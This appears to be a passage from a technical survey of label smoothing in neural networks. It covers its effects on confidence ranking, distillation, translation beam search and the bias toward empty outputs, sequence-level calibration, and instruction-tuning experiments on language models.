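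Label smoothing can make a model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) measures this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For MobileNet-v2, a small image classifier, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 92.3% with ordinary training and 88.9% with label smoothing.

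The difference matters in selective classification, where a system answers only its most confident cases. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* compares ImageNet classifiers trained from scratch that differ only in ε. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the models answered nearly everything, but increased them when the models answered only their most confident cases. When the error rate on answered cases was limited to 1%, every smoothed model could answer almost none.

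A harder test mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same categories. The models had not trained on sketches. The table shows how many errors each model made on the 9,088 pictures (a tenth of the total) it classified most confidently.

| ε | Errors, ResNet-50 | Errors, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 125 (1.4%) |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 260 (2.9%) |
| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 357 (3.9%) |
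| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 548 (6.0%) |

At ε = 0.1, ResNet-50 made nearly three times as many confident errors as without smoothing, and 296 of the 470 were on sketches.

A model that matched the smoothed target exactly would not have this problem, because the target keeps examples in the same order of confidence. The ranking suffers because a real network fits some inputs better than others, and smoothing holds down the top logit mainly when the model is right. On average, the extra downward push is

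ε × (probability that the top answer is right − 1/K),

where K is the number of classes. Suppose that a network with 1,000 classes is equally confident in two predictions, but the first is right 95% of the time and the second only 40%. With ε = 0.1, the downward push is 0.095 on the first and 0.040 on the second. Training therefore reduces confidence more in the prediction that deserves it.

Measurements on new images fit this explanation. When a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing made predictions with equal confidence, the top logit tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Without smoothing, there was little difference.

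Because the top logit still carries this information, a correction after training can use it. Logit normalization subtracts the average logit from each logit and then replaces the top probability with the score

top logit / (Σ |z(v)|^p)^(1/p),

where p is chosen on held-out data. Adding the same amount to all logits leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers this score when the logits are positive. In practice, the score counts a high top logit as a warning sign. It brought the smoothed classifiers close to the unsmoothed ones in selective classification, and did little for models trained without smoothing.

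There is little evidence on text. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* includes a small test in which LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Smoothing lowered the overall error rate but worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence. However, the test used ε = 0.6, far above the usual 0.1.

### Tighter clusters in the last layer

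The last layer compares an example's features with one output vector per class, which Müller and colleagues call a template. The closer the features are to a template, the higher that class's logit. Since the smoothed target gives all wrong classes the same probability, training moves the features towards the correct class's template and to an equal distance from all the others.

To show this, they took three classes at a time and projected the features onto the plane through the three templates. Each class formed a broad cluster without smoothing and a tight one with it, and the tight clusters usually sat at the corners of a regular triangle. One projection showed toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish). Without smoothing, some poodles were closer to the tench than others, but smoothing almost erased those differences.

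They also estimated how much information the gap between two classes' logits contained about which of 600 training images had produced it. The estimate rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing. It settled slightly above ln 2, the amount left when the gap identifies only an image's class.

Such a network can still be well calibrated. The tight clusters appear on the training images, but Müller and colleagues found that new images spread out towards the middle of the triangle, which produces a range of confidences.

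*MaxSup* measures the same loss of variation within classes. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, smoothing reduced the within-class spread of features from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images and from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images. Smoothing during ImageNet training also made the features less useful for classifying CIFAR-10 images. With the network frozen and only a new output layer trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.6%.

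MaxSup penalizes the highest logit instead of the observed class's logit. It kept more of the spread (0.293 on training images) and nearly all of the transfer accuracy (81.0%).

Smoothing did not lower the score, however, when the researchers retrained the whole network. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained vision transformer to label each region of a photograph. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 42.1% after ordinary ImageNet training and 42.4% after smoothed training. The loss of information may therefore matter most when the smoothed network stays fixed, but the two tests used different tasks, so this comparison is not conclusive.

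### The dispute over distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from a teacher network's probabilities, either alone or together with the recorded labels. If the teacher gives a picture of a 2 some probability of being a 3, the student gets information that the label doesn't contain. If label smoothing erases the differences between the probabilities of wrong classes, it should produce worse teachers.

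Müller and colleagues first noticed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that label smoothing can make a teacher more accurate but its student less accurate. A teacher trained with ordinary targets and dropout, another regularization method, had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. Replacing dropout with smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better, and sometimes worse, than networks trained directly with smoothing. Students of teachers trained without smoothing did better than both.

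Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the conclusion. They agreed that smoothing erases information, but argued that it also moves similar classes, such as the two kinds of poodle, further apart. Those classes are the hardest for a student to separate. In their experiments, they trained students only on the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1.

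| Data | Student | Accuracy, ordinary teacher | Accuracy, smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | ResNet-18 | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 82.4% |

The bird-classification teacher trained with label smoothing was 1.6 points more accurate than the one trained without it, which could explain its students' advantage. The ImageNet teachers differed in accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so those results are better evidence that smoothing did not harm distillation. In a German-to-English translation experiment, the smoothed teacher also produced the student with the higher BLEU score.

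*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) attributed the disagreement to temperature. Researchers often raise the temperature during distillation so that the student can learn from the teacher's small probabilities. A smoothed teacher still gives similar classes more probability than unrelated ones, and a higher temperature magnifies this remaining similarity. The student then represents similar classes closer together, undoing the separation Shen and colleagues had observed.

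| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary teacher | ImageNet accuracy, smoothed teacher | Translation BLEU, ordinary teacher | Translation BLEU, smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| 64 | 66.2% | 65.5% | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The ImageNet columns, which cover ResNet-18 students, fit this explanation at temperatures of 2 and 3. When the student was the larger ResNet-50, the smoothed teacher's student scored higher at temperatures of 1, 3 and 64 and only 0.1 points lower at 2. The translation columns do not show a problem specific to smoothing, because higher temperatures hurt students of both teachers about equally.

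Temperature also explains only part of the original finding. On MNIST, Müller and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's logits, which they describe as equivalent to using a high temperature. But on CIFAR-10 they used smoothed teachers at a temperature of 1, and the students still did not benefit. A smoothed model can therefore be a good teacher, but its accuracy does not reliably predict whether it will be.

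### Rare classes and long lists of classes

Shen and colleagues also looked for conditions in which smoothing fails to improve accuracy. One was long-tailed data, where a few classes have many examples and most have few. On three such image sets, smoothing lowered accuracy in 10 of 11 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points. Shen and colleagues suggest that giving every class the same share of ε biases the network towards the common classes.

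*MaxSup* reports a partly conflicting result on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. The baseline was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. When the largest class had 50 times as many examples as the smallest, adding smoothing raised overall test accuracy from 76.8% to 80.5%. However, accuracy on the moderately common classes fell from 90.4% to 75.4%, the kind of loss that Shen and colleagues had suggested.

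The gain from smoothing also seemed to depend on the number of classes. In Shen and colleagues' tests on subsets of ImageNet, the average gain was 0.88 percentage points with 100 classes, 0.46 with 500 and 0.16 with 1,000. The trend is uncertain because these averages cover only two networks, and the smaller one didn't follow it. Its gain rose from 0.36 points with 100 classes to 0.60 with 500, then became a loss of 0.15 with 1,000.

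A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, most of them rare. Some methods therefore spread ε in proportion to each word's frequency rather than uniformly, or give more of it to words similar to the observed one. Meister and colleagues note that both approaches had outperformed uniform smoothing in earlier work.

### Translation scores, likelihood and entropy

Uniform smoothing improved translation models despite their large vocabularies. Vaswani and colleagues found that it improved BLEU but worsened perplexity, and Müller and colleagues later tested whether better calibration explained this.

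In a translation experiment, raising the temperature of a model trained without label smoothing lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) and slightly raised its BLEU score, but its BLEU score never reached that of the smoothed model. At every temperature, the unsmoothed model gave the reference translations a higher likelihood than the smoothed model did. Better calibration therefore explains only part of the smoothed model's gain in BLEU, and likelihood explains none of it.

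Meister and colleagues studied entropy by training German-to-English translation models with label smoothing, the confidence penalty and regularizers that fall between the two, each at many strengths. The table gives BLEU scores from beam search keeping five partial outputs, and entropy as a fraction of its maximum. WMT'14 is the larger dataset, and IWSLT'14 consists of translated talks.

| Training loss | WMT'14 BLEU | WMT'14 entropy | IWSLT'14 BLEU | IWSLT'14 entropy |
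|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 31.1 | 0.11 | 35.7 | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 31.3 | 0.23 | 36.9 | 0.18 |
| Label smoothing, tuned | 31.7 | 0.38 | 37.2 | 0.40 |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 31.6 | 0.55 | 37.5 | 0.81 |
| Best intermediate regularizer | 32.0 | 0.47 | 37.5 | 0.56 |

Scores typically varied by less than 0.1 between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The tuned smoothing rates, converted to ε, were about 0.26 for WMT'14 and 0.33 for IWSLT'14. The usual 0.1 was therefore well below the best value for these translation models. This mattered more on WMT'14, where 0.1 gave a third of the possible gain.

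Across all the trained models, BLEU first rose with entropy and then fell. Entropy predicted BLEU better than the type of regularizer did. Its normalized mutual information with BLEU was about 0.25, against 0.05 for the type of regularizer. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Most of the variation in BLEU remained unexplained, and the best IWSLT'14 results came from models with very different entropies, so there is no single entropy level to aim for.

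On average, higher-entropy models ranked the words of the reference translation lower in the vocabulary, but they gave the reference more probability relative to their own top translation. This relative probability may matter more in beam search, which compares candidate translations with one another.

The benefit depended entirely on the decoding method. Meister and colleagues grouped another set of IWSLT'14 translation models, all convolutional, by entropy and scored them under three decoding methods.

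| Entropy, as a fraction of maximum | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search (5) | BLEU, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 | 26.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 33.6 | 35.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 1.5 |

The level of entropy that slightly improved beam search output made the output of plain sampling much worse. Sampling scored 1.5 BLEU, which means almost no overlap with the reference. BLEU penalizes good translations that differ from the reference, so some loss under sampling is expected, but useful variety cannot explain a score this low. Meister and colleagues suggest that a lower sampling temperature might fix this. The groups include models trained with every kind of regularizer, so the table does not isolate the effect of label smoothing.

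### From these models to fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning uses the same loss and softmax, so label smoothing affects the logits in the same way, including by restraining the top logit unevenly. It is less certain how much this changes the finished model, because the classifiers and translation models were trained with smoothing from the start.

The geometry of the last layer also differs between image classifiers and translation models. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 points can all be equally far apart. An image classifier usually has more dimensions than classes, so its templates can be equally far apart. Müller and colleagues examined a translation model with about 30,000 tokens in 512 dimensions, which is too many tokens for that arrangement. They still saw tight clusters in its last layer.

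They also note that an image classifier can get nearly every training example right, whereas their translator predicted only about 80% of the training tokens correctly. Their account of erased information assumes near-perfect training accuracy. A language model fine-tuned on varied responses may be more like the translator, though many passes over a small dataset could make it more like the classifier.

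The calibration results apply in fewer settings than the loss itself. Müller and colleagues measured confidence as the top probability among all classes or tokens, which smoothing lowers directly. On a multiple-choice test, rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters can cancel that reduction, so the ECE gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet do not predict calibration on such a test.

Two of the older experiments fine-tuned pretrained models, with mixed results. Meister and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a Transformer, to summarize news articles. Label smoothing raised its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, from 40.5 to 40.9, and raised the model's entropy from 8% to 20% of the maximum. The confidence penalty gave the same ROUGE-L score. Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, fine-tuned BERT, a model for analysing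 text, to find names in news reports. They tried label smoothing and left it out because it did not improve their results.

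## Beam search and the bias towards short or empty outputs

Label smoothing raised BLEU scores in the translation experiments of Vaswani and colleagues and of Meister and colleagues, which used narrow beams of four or five partial outputs. Although a wider beam searches more thoroughly, it often produces worse translations, because it finds outputs to which the model assigns a higher probability, and the most probable output tends to be too short. Label smoothing adds to this bias towards short outputs but isn't its only cause.

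### Wider beams and exact search

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested a range of beam sizes on eight language pairs. The best beam size ranged from 4 (Czech–English) to about 30 (English–Romanian). Larger beams reduced quality in almost every case, mainly because the translations became shorter. Dividing each translation's score by its length raised the peak quality for five of the eight pairs, but quality still dropped once the beam was wide enough.

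Beam search normally scores an output by adding the logarithms of its token probabilities. Every logarithm is negative, so each additional token lowers the total. An empty output contains only the end token, which marks where the text stops, so its score is a single logarithm.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for the highest-scoring possible translation of each sentence. Adding a token can only lower a translation's score, so their program could drop any partial translation that scored below the best complete one found so far. This made an exact search possible for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

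| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Sentences where search missed the best score | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that their translation model gave its highest score to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search produced good translations only because it failed to find these outputs. When they required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the best-scoring ones were still less than half its length, so the model also favoured short translations that were not empty.

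Beam width matters from the first decoding step. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.0001 there. It will not be among the four most likely tokens, so a beam of width four drops it, but a beam of several hundred may keep it. If the beam keeps it, the score of the empty output stays at ln 0.0001, or about −9.2, while the scores of the other candidates fall a little with every token.

### The length penalty in the smoothed target

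Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, point out that Stahlberg and Byrne's training settings imply that they used label smoothing, but that Stahlberg and Byrne did not compare it with an unsmoothed loss. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, worked out how label smoothing contributes to the length bias in beam search.

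They start from the optimum of the smoothed loss, p(v) = (1 − ε) q(v) + ε/V, where q is the true distribution of next tokens. For a plausible token, ε/V is negligible, so ln p(v) is close to ln q(v) + ln(1 − ε). Adding this up over an output of T tokens gives

ln p(output) ≈ ln q(output) + T ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, smoothing lowers the score by 0.105 for every token. This multiplies the probability of a 20-token output by 0.12 and the probability of a 100-token output by 0.00003.

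The empty output gains from smoothing instead. Even if the true probability of stopping at once is zero, the smoothed optimum gives the end token ε/V. A longer output does best when every one of its tokens is certain, and its probability is then (1 − ε + ε/V)^T. It can beat the empty output only if

T < ln(ε/V) / ln(1 − ε + ε/V).

For ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this limit is −12.68 / −0.1054, or 120.3 tokens. Any output of 121 tokens or more therefore scores below the empty output, whatever the input. With the 128,256 tokens of the Llama 3 vocabulary, the numerator becomes −14.06 and the limit 133.5. Quadrupling the vocabulary cuts the minimum probability of the end token to a quarter but raises the limit by only 13 tokens. The smoothing rate has a much larger effect on the limit.

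| ε | Penalty per token | Limit, 32,000 tokens | Limit, 128,256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.010 | about 1,490 | about 1,630 |
| 0.05 | −0.051 | 261 | 288 |
| 0.1 | −0.105 | 120 | 133 |
| 0.2 | −0.223 | 54 | 60 |

The limit assumes that the model fits the smoothed target perfectly, that the score is a sum with no adjustment for length, and that the search considers every possible output. No practical system meets all three assumptions. The limit is also the most favorable case for long outputs, because real text is rarely predictable at every token. If the model's average log-probability is −0.5 per token, an empty output scores higher than one of about 26 tokens, even if its end token has the minimum probability in the 32,000-token vocabulary.

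### Correcting the probabilities at decoding time

If smoothing distorts the probabilities in a known way, a decoder can reverse the distortion without retraining the model. Liang and colleagues subtract a threshold δ from every token's probability, set negative results to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. When δ equals ε/V and the model fits its target perfectly, this method recovers the true distribution and is the same correction Yamasaki and Tanaka used for logistic regression.

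Liang and colleagues tested the correction on Transformers that translated from English into four languages. The models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the searches used no length normalization. The table gives BLEU scores for models trained without smoothing and with ε = 0.1, using no correction, the theoretical threshold or a much higher threshold.

| Target language | Beam | No smoothing | Smoothed | Smoothed, δ = 0.1/V | Smoothed, δ = 100/V |
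|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| Czech | 200 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| German | 4 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.2 |
| German | 200 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| French | 4 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| French | 200 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | 4 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Chinese | 200 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 26.5 |

With a beam size of 4, the correction made almost no difference, and no threshold that Liang and colleagues tried raised a score by more than 0.3 points. With a beam size of 200, the theoretical threshold raised scores by between 0.2 and 0.9 points. The largest gain, 2.8 points for Chinese, came from a threshold a thousand times higher than the theoretical one, which removes every token with a probability below about 0.3%. That threshold does far more than undo label smoothing and is closer to the cut-offs that samplers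 use. Liang and colleagues conclude that the higher thresholds also offset noise from other sources.

The results without smoothing support that conclusion. Widening the beam from 4 to 200 lowered the unsmoothed models' scores by 0.8 to 3.8 points and the smoothed models' scores by 1.1 to 5.8. Smoothing made the drop larger for every language, though by only 0.1 points for French. The difference was largest for Chinese, but even there the drop without smoothing was about two-thirds of the drop with it.

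The effect of sentence length fits the derivation better. With a beam of 200 on English–German, the unsmoothed model scored lower than the smoothed one on short source sentences and higher on long ones. The unsmoothed model also produced longer translations.

### How smoothing raises the share of empty outputs

Label smoothing could favour the empty output by making it more probable or by making full translations less probable. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) measured both effects in translation models trained with and without smoothing at ε = 0.1. The models decoded 200 test sentences in each direction with a beam of 512. The last two columns of the table show the probability of the end token at the first step and the average probability of a token in the human translation, both as natural logarithms.

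| Direction | Smoothing | Empty outputs | End token, first step | Average reference token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | no | 43.0% | −8.94 | −0.40 |
| German–English | yes | 52.5% | −9.41 | −0.51 |
| English–German | no | 42.5% | −9.47 | −0.38 |
| English–German | yes | 52.5% | −9.65 | −0.48 |
| Japanese–Chinese | no | 2.0% | −12.78 | −0.61 |
| Japanese–Chinese | yes | 3.0% | −11.78 | −0.72 |
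| Chinese–Japanese | no | 0.5% | −12.95 | −0.47 |
| Chinese–Japanese | yes | 1.0% | −11.97 | −0.57 |

Smoothing lowered the average for reference tokens by 0.10 or 0.11 in all four directions, almost exactly the 0.105 that Liang and colleagues later derived. Its effect on the end token was inconsistent. In the two German directions, the end token became slightly less likely even though the share of empty outputs rose by about ten percentage points, so the increase must have come from the lower probability of full translations. For Japanese and Chinese, the number of empty outputs changed by one or two sentences out of 200.

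Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a 20-word translation from German. Without smoothing, the translation's score is about 20 × −0.40 = −8.0, higher than the empty output's −8.94. With smoothing, the translation's score falls to 20 × −0.51 = −10.2, below the empty output's −9.41.

The figures also help explain why the theoretical correction has so little effect. In the German directions, the end token's probability at the first step was about 20 times the minimum that smoothing guarantees, so subtracting that minimum leaves most of the probability, while a threshold of 100/V removes all of it.

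Shi and colleagues attribute the rest of the end token's probability largely to the way models represent stopping. Every training sentence ends with the same token, so the model uses one output vector to score stopping at every position. When the length of a translation is hard to predict, the model assigns some probability to lengths that never occur in training, including zero. To test this, they removed sentence pairs with unusual length combinations from the English–German training data. Without any smoothing, the share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20% when they kept the most frequent 75% of target lengths for each source length, and to 1% when they kept the most frequent 50%.

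They also gave each output length its own end token, which cut empty outputs to 2.5% or less in every direction. The models still used smoothing for ordinary words but not for the new end tokens, so the experiment does not completely separate the two causes.

Exact search gives a larger estimate of the effect of smoothing. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that the model's most probable English–German translation was empty for 64.7% of sentences with smoothing and 34.9% without. But the smoothed model scored higher on BLEU under ordinary decoding (27.2 against 26.8). Smoothing can therefore improve the translations that users see while making the model's most probable output worse. Adding machine translations of the training sentences to the training data cut the rate of empty outputs to 0.9%.

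Stopping partway through a sentence is a related error. *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho, 2021) compares the probability of stopping at each position in human translations with the probability of the remaining words. In models trained with ε = 0.1, stopping was more probable at 34% to 56% of positions, depending on the dataset. Further training with a loss that penalizes these cases cut the lowest rate to 3% and the highest to 17%. It improved translations with wide beams but not with narrow ones. This further training did not use label smoothing, so part of the change may be due to its removal.

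Riley and Chiang (2022) found no such effect in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, where they varied how much of the source sentence a translation model received. Smoothing increased entropy at every level of source information but had essentially no effect on output length under beam search, and it made sampled translations very slightly longer. They conclude that a more spread-out distribution is not enough to cause the length bias. Their result is compatible with the others if the beam is narrow enough to exclude early endings, as a beam of 4 mostly was in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

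Wide beams can also find bad outputs that are not short. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott et al., 2018) traced part of the drop in quality with wide beams to training examples whose "translation" repeats the source sentence. In English–French translation, the share of outputs that copied the source rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam of 20. Removing label smoothing would not correct these training examples.

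### Output layers that allow a probability of zero

A softmax always leaves the end token some probability, with or without smoothing. Peters and Martins replaced it with entmax, a function that can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero. In the version they used for translation,

p(v) = max(0, 1 + (z(v) − τ)/2)²,

where the constant τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the logits in the "Name a fruit." example, entmax gives 0.83 to "apple", 0.17 to "pear" and zero to the other three words. It removes "of" and "seven", but also "plum", which is a correct answer.

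Meister and colleagues showed that the usual smoothed loss becomes infinite if any token has zero probability. Peters and Martins therefore added the penalty that smoothing adds to cross-entropy, ε × [z(y) − average logit], to the loss designed for entmax. This keeps the loss finite. The gradient is still the predicted probability minus the smoothed target, so the optimum again gives every token some probability, but trained models remained fairly sparse. In German–English translation, the average share of the vocabulary with nonzero probability rose from 0.09% without smoothing to 8.7% (about 1,500 words) at ε = 0.1.

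The next table shows how often the empty output was more probable than the translation found with a beam of 5, averaged over three training runs.

| Direction | Softmax, ε = 0 | Softmax, ε = 0.1 | Entmax, ε = 0 | Entmax, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 8.1% | 22.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| English–German | 13.0% | 30.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Japanese–English | 23.1% | 34.8% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
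| English–Japanese | 14.4% | 31.2% | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Romanian–English | 9.1% | 54.0% | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| English–Romanian | 4.3% | 47.2% | 0.9% | 44.1% |

With a softmax, smoothing at ε = 0.1 made this error more common in all six directions. Entmax without smoothing nearly eliminated it and beat the smoothed softmax on BLEU in every direction except English–German. Combining entmax with ε = 0.1 gave erratic results. The Romanian models made the error often, even though smoothing made them only slightly less sparse, and the error rates for Romanian–English and both Japanese directions varied widely between training runs. A smoothing rate of 0.01 kept the average error rate below 7% in every direction and worked better with entmax than 0.1 did in five of the six. Even so, smoothing raised entmax's BLEU score in only three directions.

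### Calibration of whole outputs

Smoothing made the empty output more competitive in these softmax models but improved their token-level ECE, which fell from 0.146 to 0.078 for German–English. Peters and Martins explain that ECE measures calibration only for the most likely token, so a model can have a low ECE while giving too much of the remaining probability to the tail.

Liang and colleagues tested calibration on complete translations, using a method from Ott and colleagues. For each source sentence, they took the 200 outputs found by a beam of 200 and added up their probabilities. They also counted how often the human translation was among the 200. In a well-calibrated model, the summed probability, averaged over all source sentences, should match that frequency.

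| Model | German, total probability | German, observed frequency | French, total probability | French, observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.097 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| Smoothed | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| Smoothed, δ = 0.1/V | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.067 | 0.094 |
| Smoothed, δ = 1/V | 0.096 | 0.136 | 0.094 | 0.095 |
| Smoothed, δ = 100/V | 0.179 | 0.133 | 0.181 | 0.094 |

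The smoothed models gave their top 200 outputs a combined probability less than a third of the observed frequency with which those outputs included the human translation. The unsmoothed models' probabilities were much closer to the observed frequency. Smoothing changed the probability but barely affected the frequency. The threshold that gave the best BLEU scores at a beam of 200 also made the models overconfident, so no single correction was best for both BLEU and calibration.

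Liang and colleagues note that this contradicts the token-level results of Müller and colleagues, who found that smoothing improved calibration. Both findings can be true, because small errors multiply over a sentence. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.90 when 0.92 would be right, its ECE is only 0.02, about the level that Müller and colleagues measured for their smoothed translator. But over 30 tokens, it gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.9^30, or 0.042, when the right value is 0.92^30, or 0.082.

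### Chat models and other uses of sequence likelihood

The most probable output of a language model can be empty too. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, with 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions. For these two, most of the empty responses were to open-ended requests.

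Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be a bad one. Suppose that a request has 2^100 equally good responses and that the training data also contain ten bad ones. Each good response is so improbable that a bad one becomes the most probable output if the ten together make up more than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data. Yoshida and colleagues did not test label smoothing, but it has a similar effect on the distribution because it gives the empty response a fixed probability while the good responses share the rest.

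This bias has little direct effect on chat models, because developers rarely search for the most probable response. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems have largely stopped using beam search. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes it as better suited to translation and summarization, where the length of the output is easier to predict. Plain sampling from the smoothed optimum with the Llama 3 vocabulary would return an empty response less than once in a million times.

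Greedy decoding also avoids the length penalty, since it compares tokens within a single step and never compares outputs of different lengths. The correction at decoding time leaves greedy output unchanged because it subtracts the same amount from every token's probability and rescales the results by a common factor, so the most likely token stays the same. A model trained with smoothing can still produce different greedy responses from one trained without it, because their parameters differ.

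Translation is the main exception. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, describe beam widths of about 3 to 5 as common practice and use beam search with Tower+, a translation system built on a large language model. The results of Liang and colleagues suggest that label smoothing does little harm at these widths.

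The bias matters more when a program compares the total likelihoods of finished texts, as in reranking, which samples several responses and keeps the most probable one. If one response has 50 tokens and another has 150, smoothing at ε = 0.1 lowers the longer one's log-probability by 10.5 relative to the shorter one's, a factor of about 38,000 in probability. The total already favours short responses heavily without smoothing. At the −0.40 per token that Shi and colleagues measured for German–English, the difference would be 40 before smoothing.

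Reranking by likelihood is now uncommon. vLLM, a program for running language models, has removed best_of, a built-in option for it. WoosukKwon proposed the removal in *Deprecation of the best_of Sampling Parameter in vLLM V1*, writing that very few people used the option and that likelihood was not a reliable guide to quality.

Recommendation systems still compare candidates of unequal length. *LBR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a language model generates the title of the next product a customer might want, using a beam search restricted to titles in the catalogue. Scoring titles by their summed log-probabilities favoured products with short titles. Label smoothing could strengthen this bias, as it could in tests that score each answer option by the total likelihood of its text. At ε = 0.1, smoothing would reduce the likelihood of a 12-token option relative to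 a 4-token one by a further factor of 2.3.

Total likelihood can also serve as a measure of confidence, for example to flag doubtful answers for review. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) describes this measure as biased by length, and smoothing would make long answers look even more doubtful.

Dividing the total by the number of output tokens removes the smoothing penalty, because T ln(1 − ε) becomes the same constant for every output. Many programs make a similar adjustment. For example, the scoring function in vLLM's *beam_search* module divides by sequence length by default. But length normalization can also introduce errors. On a subset of Stahlberg and Byrne's test set, it lowered the BLEU score of beam search from 37.0 to 36.3, although it raised that of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. In Li and colleagues' recommenders, it shifted the bias towards long titles, which contain more tokens that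 are easy to predict from the ones before. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reasoning data, where longer responses had higher average log-probabilities because their later tokens were more predictable.

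## Calibration experiments in instruction tuning

Huang, Lu and Zeng tested label smoothing in instruction tuning, first in English and then, with more co-authors, in dozens of other languages. In both studies, smoothing at ε = 0.1 lowered the average calibration error for every combination of model and dataset in the main results. The size of the effect varied widely, and calibration got worse in some languages. A separate group at Beihang University reports that smoothing works better on some training examples than on others.

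### The English experiments

In their 2025 study, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B) on each of three public collections of instructions and responses (Alpaca, Tulu3Mixture, or Tulu3, and OpenHermes). For each of the nine combinations, they report one model trained with ordinary targets and one trained with ε = 0.1. They used the AdamW optimizer, batches of 128 examples and a dropout rate of 0.1 throughout, and chose each model's learning rate from four values between 0.000005 and 0.0002. They do not state whether the smoothed and unsmoothed versions shared a learning rate, and a difference in learning rate could also affect confidence.

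They tested the models on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible of four endings to a short passage) and ARC-Easy (school science questions). Each prompt contained five solved examples before the question. They used MMLU's own scoring code and adapted it to the other two tests. The code rescales the model's probabilities for the answer letters so that they add up to 1. For example, if the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.04, the model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.60/0.84, or about 0.71.

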